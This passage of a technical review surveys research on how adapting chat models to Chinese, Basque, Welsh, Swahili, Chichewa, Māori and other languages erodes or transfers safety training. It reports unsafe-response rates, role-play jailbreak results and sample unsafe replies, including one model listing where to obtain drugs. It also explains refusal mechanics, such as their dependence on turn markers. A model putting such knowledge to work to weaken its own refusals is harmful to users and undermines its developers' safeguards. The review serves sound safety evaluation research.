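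Huang and colleagues ran into this problem with Breeze, a Traditional Chinese adaptation of Mistral 7B. They added Mistral's chat vector at half strength to every layer except the input and output layers. The resulting model scored 7.77 out of 10 for following instructions, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's official chat version. Leaving out two layers discards whatever chat training had changed in them, and they report no safety results for Breeze, so whether this weakened its refusals is unknown.

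A developer could in principle keep part of those changes, because the first 32,000 rows of each layer still correspond to the original tokens. Cui and colleagues placed the new rows after them.

### Safety results by starting point

To measure safety, Huang and colleagues used a Chinese test from *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Its "crimes" category includes requests for advice on, for example, cheating an insurer out of a large payout. The "insult" category covers threats, scorn and profanity, and many of its prompts are not requests. In one, the user compares idiots to southern crops that ripen three times a year, and the unsafe reply continues the insult.

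Huang and colleagues drew 200 prompts from each of seven categories and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each reply was safe. The table gives their "unsafe rate" for insults and crimes, the average rate over all seven categories, and the share of replies in Chinese.

| Order of training | Insults | Crimes | Average of seven | Replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Chinese text, instruction tuning | 66.0% | 37.5% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
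| Chat, Chinese text, instruction tuning | 13.0% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 99.9% |
| Base, Chinese text, chat vector | 13.5% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 62.6% |
| Base, Chinese text, instruction tuning, chat vector | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 100% |

The model in the top row lacks safety training because its base model had none and 80,000 instruction pairs did not supply it. How often it was unsafe varied by topic, though. On prompts about physical harm and mental health, the rates were only 1.5% and 1.0%, perhaps because ordinary helpful advice is already a safe answer to many of them.

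The second model differs only in its starting point. Its unsafe-response rate for insults was 53 points lower, so much of Llama 2 Chat's safety training must have survived both the training on Chinese text and the instruction tuning. Nearly all the replies were in Chinese, so the safety training also carried over to that language.

The bottom row shows that adding the chat vector can transfer safety training too. Adding it to the model in the top row cut unsafe replies from 132 to 15 out of 200 for insults and from 75 to 5 for crimes, with no further training and no change in the language of the replies.

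For insults, the second row shows 26 unsafe replies against 15 in the bottom row, a difference that could be chance. For crimes it shows 29 against 5, which is too large a difference to be chance. Something in the second model's training probably weakened its behaviour on crimes, but the cause could as easily be the instruction tuning as the Chinese text. Huang and colleagues did not run this test on the chat model between the two stages.

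They also did not run it on the untouched Llama 2 Chat, so the size of any erosion is unknown. The adapted model answered 14.5% of the crime prompts unsafely, which would be an increase of 12.5 points if the original model's rate were 2%, and no increase if the original's rate were also 14.5%.

In sample replies, the adapted chat model's remaining safety behaviour was inconsistent. It politely declined to teach a user dirty words, but when asked how to obtain drugs, it listed pharmacies, black markets and the internet. The model with both instruction tuning and the chat vector refused the two requests in Chinese.

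### Toxicity and role-play attacks

Huang and colleagues ran a toxicity test that leaves instruction tuning out of the comparison. They gave the models about 2,200 openings from web text, more than half chosen because they tend to provoke toxic continuations. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the outputs from 0 to 1. On Chinese prompts, the average was 0.16 for the base model after continued pretraining, 0.11 for the chat model after the same training, and 0.07 for the base model with both continued pretraining and the chat vector.

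So the output was less toxic when the chat training was added after the Chinese text than when the order was reversed, which is consistent with raw text alone eroding some of the safety training. But as in Li and Lee's test, language may explain part of the difference, because the model with the vector may have written many of its replies in English. English prompts largely avoid that problem, and on them the gap was smaller, 0.11 against 0.08. The base model with continued pretraining scored 0.32.

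The chat vector also preserved the ability to converse in English. In a separate experiment with 7-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 rated answers to 80 general questions on a 10-point scale. In English, Llama 2 Chat scored 7.91, the base model with continued pretraining and the chat vector scored 7.04, and the model with continued pretraining and instruction tuning scored 1.64. Huang and colleagues did not test how these models handled harmful requests in English.

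Huang and colleagues also attacked the models with 1,000 prompts that ask the model to play a character, such as a terrorist, and answer in that role. Here the instruction-tuned model with the chat vector lost its advantage over the adapted chat model. It gave unsafe answers to 32.1% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for the adapted chat model and 46.6% for the instruction-tuned model without the vector. The model with the vector but no instruction tuning had the lowest rate, 23.0%, perhaps because it was worse at staying in character or more often answered in English.

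### A base model that was already fairly safe

Starting from a base model can lead to better scores than the poor ones in the top row. Huang and colleagues also tested Chinese-Alpaca, a version of Chinese-LLaMA that its own developers had instruction-tuned. Without a chat vector, its unsafe-response rate was 5.0% for insults and 3.0% for crimes, both lower than the adapted chat model's rates.

According to the project's *FAQ* (2023), the developers began with the base version of Llama 2, so Meta's safety training cannot explain the model's refusals. The most likely explanation is the instruction data, much of which the developers collected from ChatGPT. They also cite this data to explain why the model claims to be ChatGPT. If a model can learn a name from such data, it could also learn to refuse.

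ChatGPT's involvement is not enough by itself, since the other model was at 66.0% after training on instructions that GPT-4 wrote. The number of examples may matter. Cui and colleagues used between 2 million and 4.3 million for the first generation of their models, while Huang and colleagues used 80,000. The number of refusals among those examples may matter more, but neither team reports it. The two models also learned from different Chinese text, so this explanation is plausible but has not been tested in a controlled comparison.

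### Half a vector and answers in English

Adding the full chat vector to Chinese-LLaMA made the model start answering Chinese prompts in English. Huang and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the vector by 0.5 before adding it.

| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Insults | Crimes | Average of seven | Replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Full vector only | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 20.9% |
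| Half vector only | 47.5% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 99.9% |
| Instruction tuning, full vector | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 48.1% |
| Instruction tuning, half vector | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 100% |

Without instruction tuning, neither strength of the vector was satisfactory. The full vector made the model safe, but only 20.9% of its replies were in Chinese. The half vector restored the Chinese replies, but nearly half the replies to insult prompts were unsafe. It also lowered the model's instruction-following score from 7.07 to 4.61 out of 10, so the model behaved much less like a full chat model.

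The safety that the full vector produced does not seem to have been limited to English replies. The model gave 10 unsafe replies to the 1,400 prompts, and about 293 of its replies were in Chinese. Even if all 10 unsafe replies were in Chinese, only 3.4% of the Chinese replies were unsafe, far below the 16.2% for the half vector.

But the model may have switched to English specifically when it refused. It answered ordinary questions in Chinese 65.0% of the time, three times as often as safety prompts. Similarly, the Traditional Chinese model with the vector and no instruction tuning answered in Chinese on 92.5% of ordinary questions and 62.6% of safety prompts, and its refusal to the question about drugs was in English. If the first model did switch to English to refuse, its Chinese replies would mostly be to milder prompts, and their low unsafe rate would be weak evidence that it can refuse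 in Chinese.

Instruction tuning in Chinese seems to help the models answer in Chinese. The Traditional Chinese model answered every safety prompt in Chinese once it had both the tuning and the full vector, and Chinese-Alpaca did so with the half vector. The evidence from Chinese-Alpaca is weaker because the model had few unsafe replies to remove. For Korean, Huang and colleagues measured only helpfulness and the language of the answers, so all of their safety evidence comes from the Chinese models. No human checked the automatic judgements.

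Huang and colleagues leave open how to choose the vector's strength. Developers also have reasons unrelated to language for reducing it. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) tests fractions from zero to one on ordinary open-weight models, following an earlier experiment in which partial strength improved question answering. A developer who chose the fraction only to improve knowledge or fluency could end up with a model like Chinese-LLaMA with the vector at half strength, which answered in Chinese 99.9% of the time and failed on 47.5% of the insult prompts.

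## Basque, Welsh and Swahili versions of Llama 3.1

Unlike Huang and colleagues, Sarasua and colleagues also ran their safety test on the original chat model, the chat version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They compared it with three Basque versions built from it or from its base model, and tested all four in Basque and English.

The paper's own method, *DIPLomA*, uses the chat vector approach but includes some English text in the continued pretraining. The adapted model kept Llama 3.1's vocabulary, so the method could add the vector to every weight.

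### Safe answers in Basque and English

Two of the Basque models start from Llama-eus, a base model that the same three researchers describe in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*. They trained all the weights of the base Llama 3.1 on just over 500 million words of Basque and about 300 million tokens of English web text, and went through the mixture four times. This took about 3,600 updates of roughly two million tokens each. The model's average score on English benchmarks fell by about two points.

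For *DIPLomA*, Sarasua and colleagues instruction-tuned one copy of Llama-eus and added the chat vector to another. For the third Basque model, they gave the original chat model the same instruction tuning without training it on raw Basque text. The instructions were 261,000 requests and answers that Llama 3 models generated in English and the team machine-translated into Basque. English examples made up a fifth of the final mixture.

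The safety test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, which a native speaker translated into Basque. Native speakers judged the Basque replies and GPT-4o judged the English ones. A reply counted as safe if it clearly refused or redirected the request and gave no usable hints. The judges marked a reply "unassessable" if it was too incoherent to classify. All figures in the table are out of 100.

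| Model | Safe, Basque | Safe, English | Instructions followed, Basque | Instructions followed, English | Correct Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 7 | 94 | 15 | 81 | 37 |
| Chat model, instruction tuning | 23 | 90 | 45 | 77 | 58 |
| Llama-eus, instruction tuning | 5 | 15 | 42 | 63 | 76 |
| Llama-eus, chat vector | 55 | 94 | 69 | 76 | 79 |

The instruction-tuned Llama-eus gave only 15 safe answers in English. Llama-eus comes from the base model, not the chat model that scored 94, so it had no safety training to lose, though Sarasua and colleagues call the result a dramatic drop. The bottom row supports this reading, because the same Llama-eus weights reach 94 in English once the chat vector is added. The Basque text had therefore not made the model unable to refuse. The instruction-tuned version hadn't learned to refuse from its 261,000 translated examples.

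The chat model already had safety training, and after instruction tuning it still gave 90 safe answers out of 100 in English. The drop of four could easily be chance, so ordinary instruction tuning did little damage here. The data may have helped, since a fifth of it was English and its answers, written by Llama 3 models, probably resembled the chat model's own. *Unforgotten Safety* found that other harmless data can do more damage. This model wasn't trained on raw Basque text, so its score doesn't show what continued pretraining does to a chat model.

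The chat vector gave the best Basque result, 55 safe answers, but left 45 harmful requests without one, compared with 6 in English. Weak Basque explains little of this gap. When GPT-4o judged both languages, the merged model followed 72 ordinary instructions in Basque and 76 in English, a difference of 4, while the difference in safe answers was 32. The chat vector carried almost all of the model's general helpfulness into Basque but only some of its refusals, so the safety gap is a case of non-transfer. The study did not test for over-refusal, but a model that refused everything could not have followed so many ordinary instructions.

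Orai NLP, the company where the three researchers work, has released the merged model for anyone to download as *Llama eus 8B DIPLomA*. It has also released the instruction-tuned Llama-eus, which gave 5 safe answers in Basque and 15 in English, but that model's download page showed only two downloads in the previous month.

### Poor comprehension and the score of 7

The original chat model's total of 7 safe answers in Basque seems very poor, but Sainz, Perez and colleagues found in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* that the same model answered only 8% of unsafe Basque prompts harmfully. They attribute this to poor comprehension, because the model often gave inconsistent replies that happened to be harmless.

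The two results can both be right, because *DIPLomA* does not count an incoherent reply as safe, and Sainz and colleagues do not count it as a violation. A model that gave 7 refusals, 8 harmful answers and 85 incoherent replies out of 100 would match both studies. The actual split is unknown, because Sarasua and colleagues do not report how many replies could not be assessed, and the two studies used different prompts.

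Poor comprehension probably accounts for much of the 7, though. The model followed 15 of 100 ordinary Basque instructions and wrote acceptable Basque in 37 replies. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* used a stricter marking scheme on the same kind of test, and a native speaker rated 6 of the model's replies correct, 26 partly correct and 68 wrong. In English, 91 were correct.

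The instruction-tuned Llama-eus has almost the same safety score, 5, but probably for a different reason. It wrote acceptable Basque in 76 of its replies to ordinary instructions, so most of its failures on harmful requests were probably usable harmful answers. Similarly, the rise from 7 to 55 with the chat vector does not mean that harmful answers became rarer. If the original model gave about 8 harmful answers and the merged model gave close to 45, the merged model is more dangerous in Basque, even though it gave eight times as many safe answers.

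Hausa is an extreme case. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model had a 100% refusal rate on 500 harmful Hausa prompts. It was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts, and manual inspection showed that it often failed to engage with the Hausa at all. *AfriGuard* (2026) deals with this problem by scoring safety and language quality separately, so a fluent refusal and harmless nonsense fall into different categories.

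### Raw Basque text on the chat model

Sainz and colleagues also trained the chat model itself on raw Basque text, an approach missing from *DIPLomA*. They used about 3.5 billion tokens, mixed with a million English instructions and answers sampled from the same chat model. For comparison, they gave the base model the same training. Three people labelled the replies and agreed on about 97% of the unsafe prompts. The table gives the unsafe-response rates, called violation rates in the study.

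| Model | Basque | English |
|---|---|---|
| 8B chat model, original | 8% | 4% |
| 8B chat model, after training | 24% | 16% |
| 8B base model, after training | 44% | 20% |
| 70B chat model, original | 20% | 8% |
| 70B chat model, after training | 4% | 4% |

The rise from 4% to 16% in English could be erosion, since the model has no trouble understanding English. But the test had only 50 prompts, some of them harmless, and every rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that 25 prompts were unsafe. The rise would then be from one harmful answer to four. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the English rate fell. The test is too small and its results too mixed to show that the Basque text eroded the safety training.

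In Basque, the 8B chat model's rise in harmful answers from 8% to 24% must partly reflect better comprehension. The original 70B model also fits this explanation, because it understood Basque much better than the original 8B model and gave harmful answers more often. Adaptation then lowered the 70B model's rate to 4%, so a model can become both more fluent and safer. Sainz and colleagues conclude that much of the chat model's safety training carries over to the adapted model. The comparison between starting points supports this conclusion and agrees with Huang and colleagues' results for Chinese.

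### Replay of English text

The English text in Llama-eus's training mixture is an example of replay, in which developers mix in some text from the original language so that the model forgets less. To measure its effect, Sarasua and colleagues repeated the continued pretraining without the English text and then added the same chat vector. GPT-4o judged all the replies in this comparison, so the Basque safety score for the model trained with English text is 62 rather than the 55 from native speakers' judgments.

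| Text in continued pretraining | Safe, Basque | Safe, English | Instructions followed, Basque | Instructions followed, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% Basque, 20% English | 62 | 94 | 72 | 76 |
| Basque only | 72 | 72 | 70 | 10 |

Without replay, the merged model gave 22 fewer safe answers in English. The Basque text had changed the weights to which the researchers added the chat vector, and the vector then worked less well in English. This is not quite erosion, because the safety training was part of the vector and so came after the Basque text, but the effect on an English-speaking user is the same.

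English instruction-following fell from 76 to 10, yet the model still gave 72 safe answers. One possible explanation is that it answered English prompts in Basque. The judge's instructions required fluent English for ordinary requests, but a refusal in Basque could still pass as safe. Sarasua and colleagues do not report the language of the replies, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

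The safety score in Basque was 10 points higher when the training included no English. Sarasua and colleagues suggest this reflects a trade-off between specialising in one language and keeping others. The difference could also be chance, since the comparison used 100 prompts and one training run of each kind.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) studied why replay helps. They continued pretraining the base version of Llama 2 7B on Basque, once with English making up 20% of the tokens and once without any English. Both models became about equally good at predicting Basque text, but on multiple-choice questions in Basque, the model with English replay scored 34.1%, while the model without it scored 28.9%, hardly better than the original model's 27.4%.

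The difference came from in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. Elhady and colleagues tested it with puzzles that require no Basque. In one, the prompt contains several lists of three numbers, each followed by its largest number, and the model must add the largest number to a new list. The original model solved 44.7% of the puzzles. Without English in the training data, the score dropped almost to zero in the first few training steps and later recovered only to 20.1%. With English included, it ended at 43.4%.

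The weights also changed sharply early in training. The Basque-only run moved them further from their original values in its first 10 steps than the run with English did in all 10,000. Switching abruptly to a new language produces large updates, and including some English text makes the change more gradual.

This explanation led to two remedies that need less English text. Using English in only the first 1,000 steps preserved in-context learning nearly as well as using it throughout, scoring 42.9%. Repeatedly averaging the current weights with earlier ones, which limits how far they can move, reached 42.7% with no English. Replay was less reliable in other languages. When Elhady and colleagues adapted Llama 2 to Arabic and Indonesian with 20% English, the puzzle score still fell to 32.6% and 30.8%, respectively.

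The loss of in-context learning cannot explain the result in *DIPLomA*. When Elhady and colleagues adapted Llama 3.1 8B to Basque, its puzzle score hardly changed, going from 41.3% to 42.0% when the training data included English and to 41.2% when it didn't. They think this is because the newer model had already learned some Basque. Large early updates to the weights could still plausibly spoil the chat vector, but Elhady and colleagues measured the change in weights only in Llama 2 and ran no safety tests. A useful next experiment would be to include English in only the first tenth of training, add the chat vector, and test whether the model still refuses harmful requests in English.

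### Welsh, Swahili and other parent models

Sarasua and colleagues repeated their method for Welsh and Swahili, using 389 million and 490 million words of web text and the same 20% share of English. They also made Basque versions of three smaller models, two from Llama 3.2 and one from Google's Gemma 2. In the table, "before" means the original chat model and "after" means the adapted base model with the chat vector. GPT-4o judged all the replies, and the figures are again out of 100.

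| Parent model and target language | Safe in target language, before | After | Safe in English, before | After | Target-language instructions followed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 14 | 62 | 94 | 94 | 20 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Welsh | 21 | 86 | 94 | 95 | 11 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 26 | 79 | 94 | 95 | 12 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Basque | 4 | 44 | 98 | 93 | 4 | 40 |
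| Llama 3.2 1B, Basque | 1 | 21 | 92 | 97 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Basque | 20 | 85 | 100 | 98 | 7 | 52 |

English safety stayed within five points of the original in every case, the most consistent result in the study. A model can therefore go through continued pretraining with replay, followed by the chat vector, and keep its English refusals nearly intact.

The target-language scores vary much more. Welsh scored 86, Swahili 79 and Basque 62, although the Swahili model followed fewer ordinary instructions than the Basque one. Oppong and colleagues had also found relatively good transfer to Swahili in Llama. However, the test itself may explain some of the difference, because Google Translate produced the Welsh and Swahili prompts and no native speaker checked the judgements.

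In Basque, where native speakers also checked the answers, GPT-4o labeled 3 to 7 more answers per model as safe than they did. Its labels matched theirs on 89% to 96% of answers. If GPT-4o also overcounted safe answers in Welsh and Swahili, the true scores are a little lower, but the improvements are far too large to come from its errors alone.

After adaptation, larger Llama models were safer in Basque and better at following instructions. But Gemma 2, with only 2 billion parameters, gave 85 safe answers in Basque, against 62 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, even though it followed fewer instructions. The safety that the chat vector can transfer evidently depends on the parent model's safety training as well as its size. Gemma 2 had also refused far more often than Llama 3.1 in the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested.

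The company has since released Basque versions of Gemma 2 in two sizes. According to Orai NLP's *Gemma Kimu 9b it*, the larger one follows 71 of 100 Basque instructions, compared with 57 for the original. For safety results, the page refers to the *DIPLomA* paper, which tested only a 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

### How much of the chat vector to add

All these results use the chat vector at full strength. Sarasua and colleagues also tried smaller fractions of it on the 8B Basque model. The model followed instructions best at full strength, but at 0.6 it predicted Basque text better, and the number of replies in correct Basque rose from 79 to 88. They suggest that around 0.6 may be a better balance.

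They did not measure safety at a strength of 0.6, although a developer who wants natural Basque has a good reason to choose it. Huang and colleagues' Chinese-LLaMA became much less safe when they halved the vector. The Basque model might behave differently, since it already answers in Basque at full strength, but only a test could show whether its 55 safe answers would still be safe at 0.6.

Merging can also harm instruction-following. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) merged chat models with base models specialised in Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish. This worked well overall, but instruction-following remained partly sensitive to merging, and the paper calls for ways to preserve alignment during language transfer.

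### Bias and toxicity in Chichewa and Māori models

Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, built merged models for Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and Māori. They started from the 4- and 12-billion-parameter base versions of Google's Gemma 3. For continued pretraining, they used equal parts of real target-language text, text machine-translated from English, and English text. They then instruction-tuned each model in English and the target language and merged it with Gemma 3's official chat version.

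Their merging formula has separate strengths for the chat vector and for everything the language model has learned. They made the two strengths add up to 1, so the formula reduces to a weighted average. For Chichewa, they used:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.4\,\theta_{\text{chat}} + 0.6\,\theta_{\text{language}}$$

*DIPLomA* keeps all of the language training and all of the chat vector, whereas this average weakens both. Zamir and colleagues chose 0.6 based on benchmark scores, without considering safety. It gave the best combined score in English and Chichewa, and a similar value worked best for Māori.

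They then ran three tests of the models' behaviour in English. BBQ measures whether a model answers correctly when a question could lead it to rely on a stereotype. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts concern toxic language. Higher scores are better on BBQ and ToxiGen, but lower scores are better on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | BBQ | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, original chat version | 59.3 | 81.5 | 0.35 |
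| Chichewa 4B, before merging | 48.7 | 42.5 | 4.79 |
| Chichewa 4B, merged | 54.3 | 77.6 | 1.44 |
| Māori 4B, before merging | 45.8 | 43.3 | 5.87 |
| Māori 4B, merged | 55.4 | 79.5 | 1.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B, original chat version | 67.4 | 86.2 | 0.21 |
| Chichewa 12B, before merging | 54.4 | 60.6 | 4.26 |
| Chichewa 12B, merged | 70.6 | 86.5 | 0.85 |
| Māori 12B, before merging | 58.2 | 60.1 | 4.36 |
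| Māori 12B, merged | 69.3 | 86.5 | 0.85 |

The unmerged models did worst on every test. This again mostly reflects a lack of safety training rather than its erosion, because the models were built from base models and had only their developers' own instruction tuning. Zamir and colleagues had removed toxic material from the raw text, but that evidently was not a substitute for safety training.

Merging recovered most of the difference. The 12B models matched or slightly beat the original on bias and ToxiGen, while the 4B models remained a few points behind. On RealToxicityPrompts, all four merged models were still about four times as toxic as the originals, although the scores were low. Adapting a chat model rather than a base model can also preserve this kind of behaviour. On a Basque version of BBQ, the original 8B chat model scored 71.0%, the version Sainz and colleagues adapted from it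 scored 70.8%, and the one they adapted from the base model scored 51.7%.

*BYOL* also includes a machine-translated version of TruthfulQA, on which the merged models beat the original chat models. In Chichewa, the score rose from 28.8 to 36.1 for the 4B model and from 17.4 to 37.0 for the 12B model. In Māori, it rose from 36.2 to 42.6 for the 4B model and from 31.1 to 49.6 for the 12B model. Some of the improvement probably comes from better comprehension, as with Qwen2.5. The original 12B model also scored lower than the original 4B model in both languages, which is strange because it was better at most other tasks. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the models became more honest.

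None of the tests in *BYOL* measured refusals, and the bias and toxicity results are all in English, so they cannot reveal a gap like the one in *DIPLomA*, where the merged Basque model gave 94 safe answers in English and 55 in Basque. Zamir and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that merging alone probably won't make a model reliably safe across languages. They recommend building separate tests of harmful requests, bias and toxicity for low-resource languages, with new examples from the communities that speak them. They also suggest training small guard models, each for one language or a few related ones, to screen a chat model's inputs and outputs.

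## Adapting a chat model with raw text and a larger vocabulary

Zamir and colleagues could merge their Chichewa and Māori models with Gemma 3's chat version because Google had released both the chat and the base weights. Some companies release only a chat model. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, Microsoft withholds the base versions of Phi-3 and Phi-4 for safety reasons, and EXAONE-3.5 is also available only as a chat model. Instruction data can be just as hard to get. Aya, a large multilingual collection, has only 472 manually annotated examples in Burmese. A developer who has only a chat model and some raw text has to train the chat model on that text.

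Li and Lee adapted Llama 2 Chat with raw text and a larger vocabulary but did not test refusals. Sainz and colleagues tested a model on harmful requests, but used too few prompts to determine whether training on raw text had eroded its safety training.

### English safety after raw text alone

The larger test is in a December 2025 paper on Source-Shielded Updates, a method for limiting what a model forgets. Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of OLMo 2, an Allen Institute for AI model whose training data is fully documented. They chose Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, each at least 840 times rarer than English in Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied most of OLMo 2's training text. They trained each model on 200 million tokens of one language, without mixing in English text or adding new vocabulary.

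They measured safety in English with the Tülu 3 safety suite, which averages several tests of how models handle harmful requests. Ordinary continued pretraining, which can change every weight, lowered the score from 85.1 to 79.7 out of 100 for the 7B model and from 82.1 to 73.7 for the 13B model. The score fell in all ten combinations of model and language.

This is the clearest evidence so far that raw text erodes safety training, because both models were already competent in English and each is compared with the checkpoint it was adapted from. If the score is roughly the share of prompts that a model handles correctly, failures rose by about a third in the smaller model and by nearly half in the larger one. But refusals held up better than some other English abilities. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the 13B model's score fell from 76.3%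 to 44.8%.

The loss of safety varied across languages and model sizes with no obvious pattern. Training on Hausa text lowered the 13B model's safety by 16.4 points but the 7B model's by only 4.4. With Amharic, the 13B model lost 2.9 points and the 7B model lost 5.1. Each combination was trained only once, so it is impossible to tell whether some languages do more harm than others. The amount of text may matter more. The 7B model lost 1.6 points after 20 million tokens of Igbo and 3.5 points after 200 million.

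Some of the loss could also be measurement error. Adapted models sometimes answered English requests in a mix of English and the target language, and an automatic judge may misclassify a refusal written that way. Yamaguchi and colleagues counted mixed-language replies only on ordinary requests, where one training method produced them 16.9% of the time. They also report only the suite's average, which could mask a larger loss on one kind of harmful request.

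### Choosing which weights to freeze

Source-Shielded Updates freezes half of the columns in each weight matrix before training begins. To choose them, it runs 500 examples from OLMo 2's own English instruction data through the model and records how active each input to each matrix is. The score for the weight in row *i* and column *j* is:

$$s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here θ is the weight and the second factor is the overall size of input *j* across the examples. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is often active. Adding up each column gives:

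$$S_j = \sum_i s_{ij}$$

The method then freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals. Here is an invented matrix with two rows and four columns.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.4, −0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Sum of weight sizes | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Size of input | 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Column score | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
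| Frozen | yes | no | no | yes |

A rule based only on weight size would have frozen columns 2 and 3 instead, leaving the two most active inputs unprotected.

Continued pretraining on the new text leaves the frozen columns unchanged and updates the rest of the matrix. The input and output layers stay fully trainable. Scoring the 7B model took about 95 seconds on one GPU, compared with nine and a half hours of training.

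The rival methods restrict training in other ways. AdaLoRA is an adapter like the ones Li and Lee tried. HFT freezes about half of the model's matrices at random. GMT drops the smaller half of the weight changes, as measured on the target-language text. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried two variants of their own method, one that freezes random columns and one that chooses what to freeze by the size of the weights alone. The table gives averages over the five languages. Translation scores are for English into the target language and measure overlap with a reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

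| Method | English safety, 7B | English safety, 13B | English instructions followed, 13B | Translation, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 85.1 | 82.1 | 76.3% | 22.4 |
| Full continued pretraining | 79.7 | 73.7 | 44.8% | 33.6 |
| GMT | 79.5 | 75.5 | 49.7% | 33.5 |
| HFT | 82.6 | 78.5 | 63.1% | 33.7 |
| AdaLoRA | 82.4 | 79.9 | 71.9% | 23.0 |
| Source-Shielded Updates, weight size only | 82.2 | 77.6 | 57.2% | 32.8 |
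| Source-Shielded Updates, random columns | 83.5 | 78.3 | 63.0% | 33.6 |
| Source-Shielded Updates | 85.0 | 80.5 | 73.0% | 34.1 |

The full method kept nearly all of the English safety score and learned the new languages as well as unrestricted training did. With AdaLoRA, the 13B model was almost as safe, but its translation hardly improved, so AdaLoRA is a poor choice for language adaptation.

Freezing random columns recovered about 70% as much safety as the full method at both model sizes, so scoring accounted for only part of the protection. Scoring made a bigger difference to instruction-following.

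Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that freezing whole columns protects a complete output of the matrix. This explanation is shaky, because by their own definition a column holds the weights for one *input*. The results still favour freezing columns. For Igbo, the 7B model scored 85.1 on safety with frozen columns, 84.6 with frozen rows and 82.9 with weights frozen individually.

Developers can apparently do without a model's original instruction data. When the team chose the columns using Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, the Igbo model scored 84.9.

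Source-Shielded Updates had almost no safety benefit on a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, released in November 2025. The model scored 78.6 on safety before adaptation to Igbo, 77.8 after full continued pretraining and 78.1 with Source-Shielded Updates. Newer chat training may be harder to erode, but adapting to Igbo had also caused the smallest safety loss in the older 7B model, so a test with Nepali or Hausa would be more informative.

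None of these experiments tested refusals in the target languages, so a developer could preserve every English refusal this way and still release a model that answers harmful requests in Hausa.

### Adding tokens for a new script

Keeping OLMo 2's vocabulary made the experiment cleaner, but it makes a model slow in languages like Amharic because it splits their text into more tokens. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary by joining characters or bytes that often occur together in its training text. Common English words become single tokens, while words in a script that is rare in that text may stay in small pieces. An Amharic letter takes three bytes in the standard text encoding, so ጥያቄ, the three-letter word for "question", could need up to nine tokens.

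A model produces one token per step, so splitting text into more tokens slows its answers. In their earlier study of a method called ElChat, Yamaguchi and colleagues report that Amharic needs 3.48 times as many steps with Qwen2.5's original vocabulary as with an extended one.

To extend the vocabulary, they train a second tokenizer on text in the target language. It has 50,000 tokens, and they take the 10,000 most frequent ones that the chat model lacks.

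Each new token's rows in the input and output layers start as the average of the rows for the pieces the original tokenizer would have split it into. If the original tokenizer split ጥያቄ into nine pieces, its new input row starts as the average of those pieces' nine input rows. An average ignores the order of the pieces, and a fragment of a letter means little by itself, so the model has to learn most of the token's meaning from the raw text.

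Yamaguchi and colleagues then continued pretraining on 500 million tokens. They trained only the input and output layers, plus the first two and last two of the layers in between. They left out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, because raw text has no turns.

This procedure could disturb refusals, though the following explanation is a hypothesis. A chat model learns to refuse at the position right after the marker that opens its turn. Training on text without markers does nothing to preserve their effect, and it can still change their weights in the output layer.

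Vocabulary extension may also disrupt the first words of a refusal. A reply that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal, so a small change in the probability of the first token could change the whole answer. The extension adds 10,000 candidates for that position, none of which appeared in safety training. Harmful requests also arrive in unfamiliar tokens, and the model may fail to connect them with the requests it learned to refuse. But better tokens could help it understand a request and recognise the harm.

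No published study appears to have tested whether any of these effects changes how often a model refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how much the turn markers matter for other abilities, but not for refusal.

### Separating new tokens from new text

ElChat attempts two repairs after training. It first blends the retrained layers with the originals. For the two older models, the blend is 30% original in the outermost layers and 50% in the next ones. ElChat then copies the turn markers' original weights back into the input and output layers.

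The study also includes chat models trained on the same text without new tokens, so readers can separate the effect of the text from that of the vocabulary. The next table gives percentage scores in English, averaged over seven target languages for the two older models and three for Qwen3. The instruction test is again IFEval, and the maths test uses word problems, with worked examples in earlier conversation turns.

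| English test | Original | Raw text | Raw text and new tokens | ElChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | 70 | 37 | 40 | 54 |
| Instructions, Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 30 | 34 | 47 |
| Instructions, Qwen3 14B | 65 | 61 | 55 | 60 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5 7B | 70 | 67 | 51 | 70 |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 49 | 33 | 59 |
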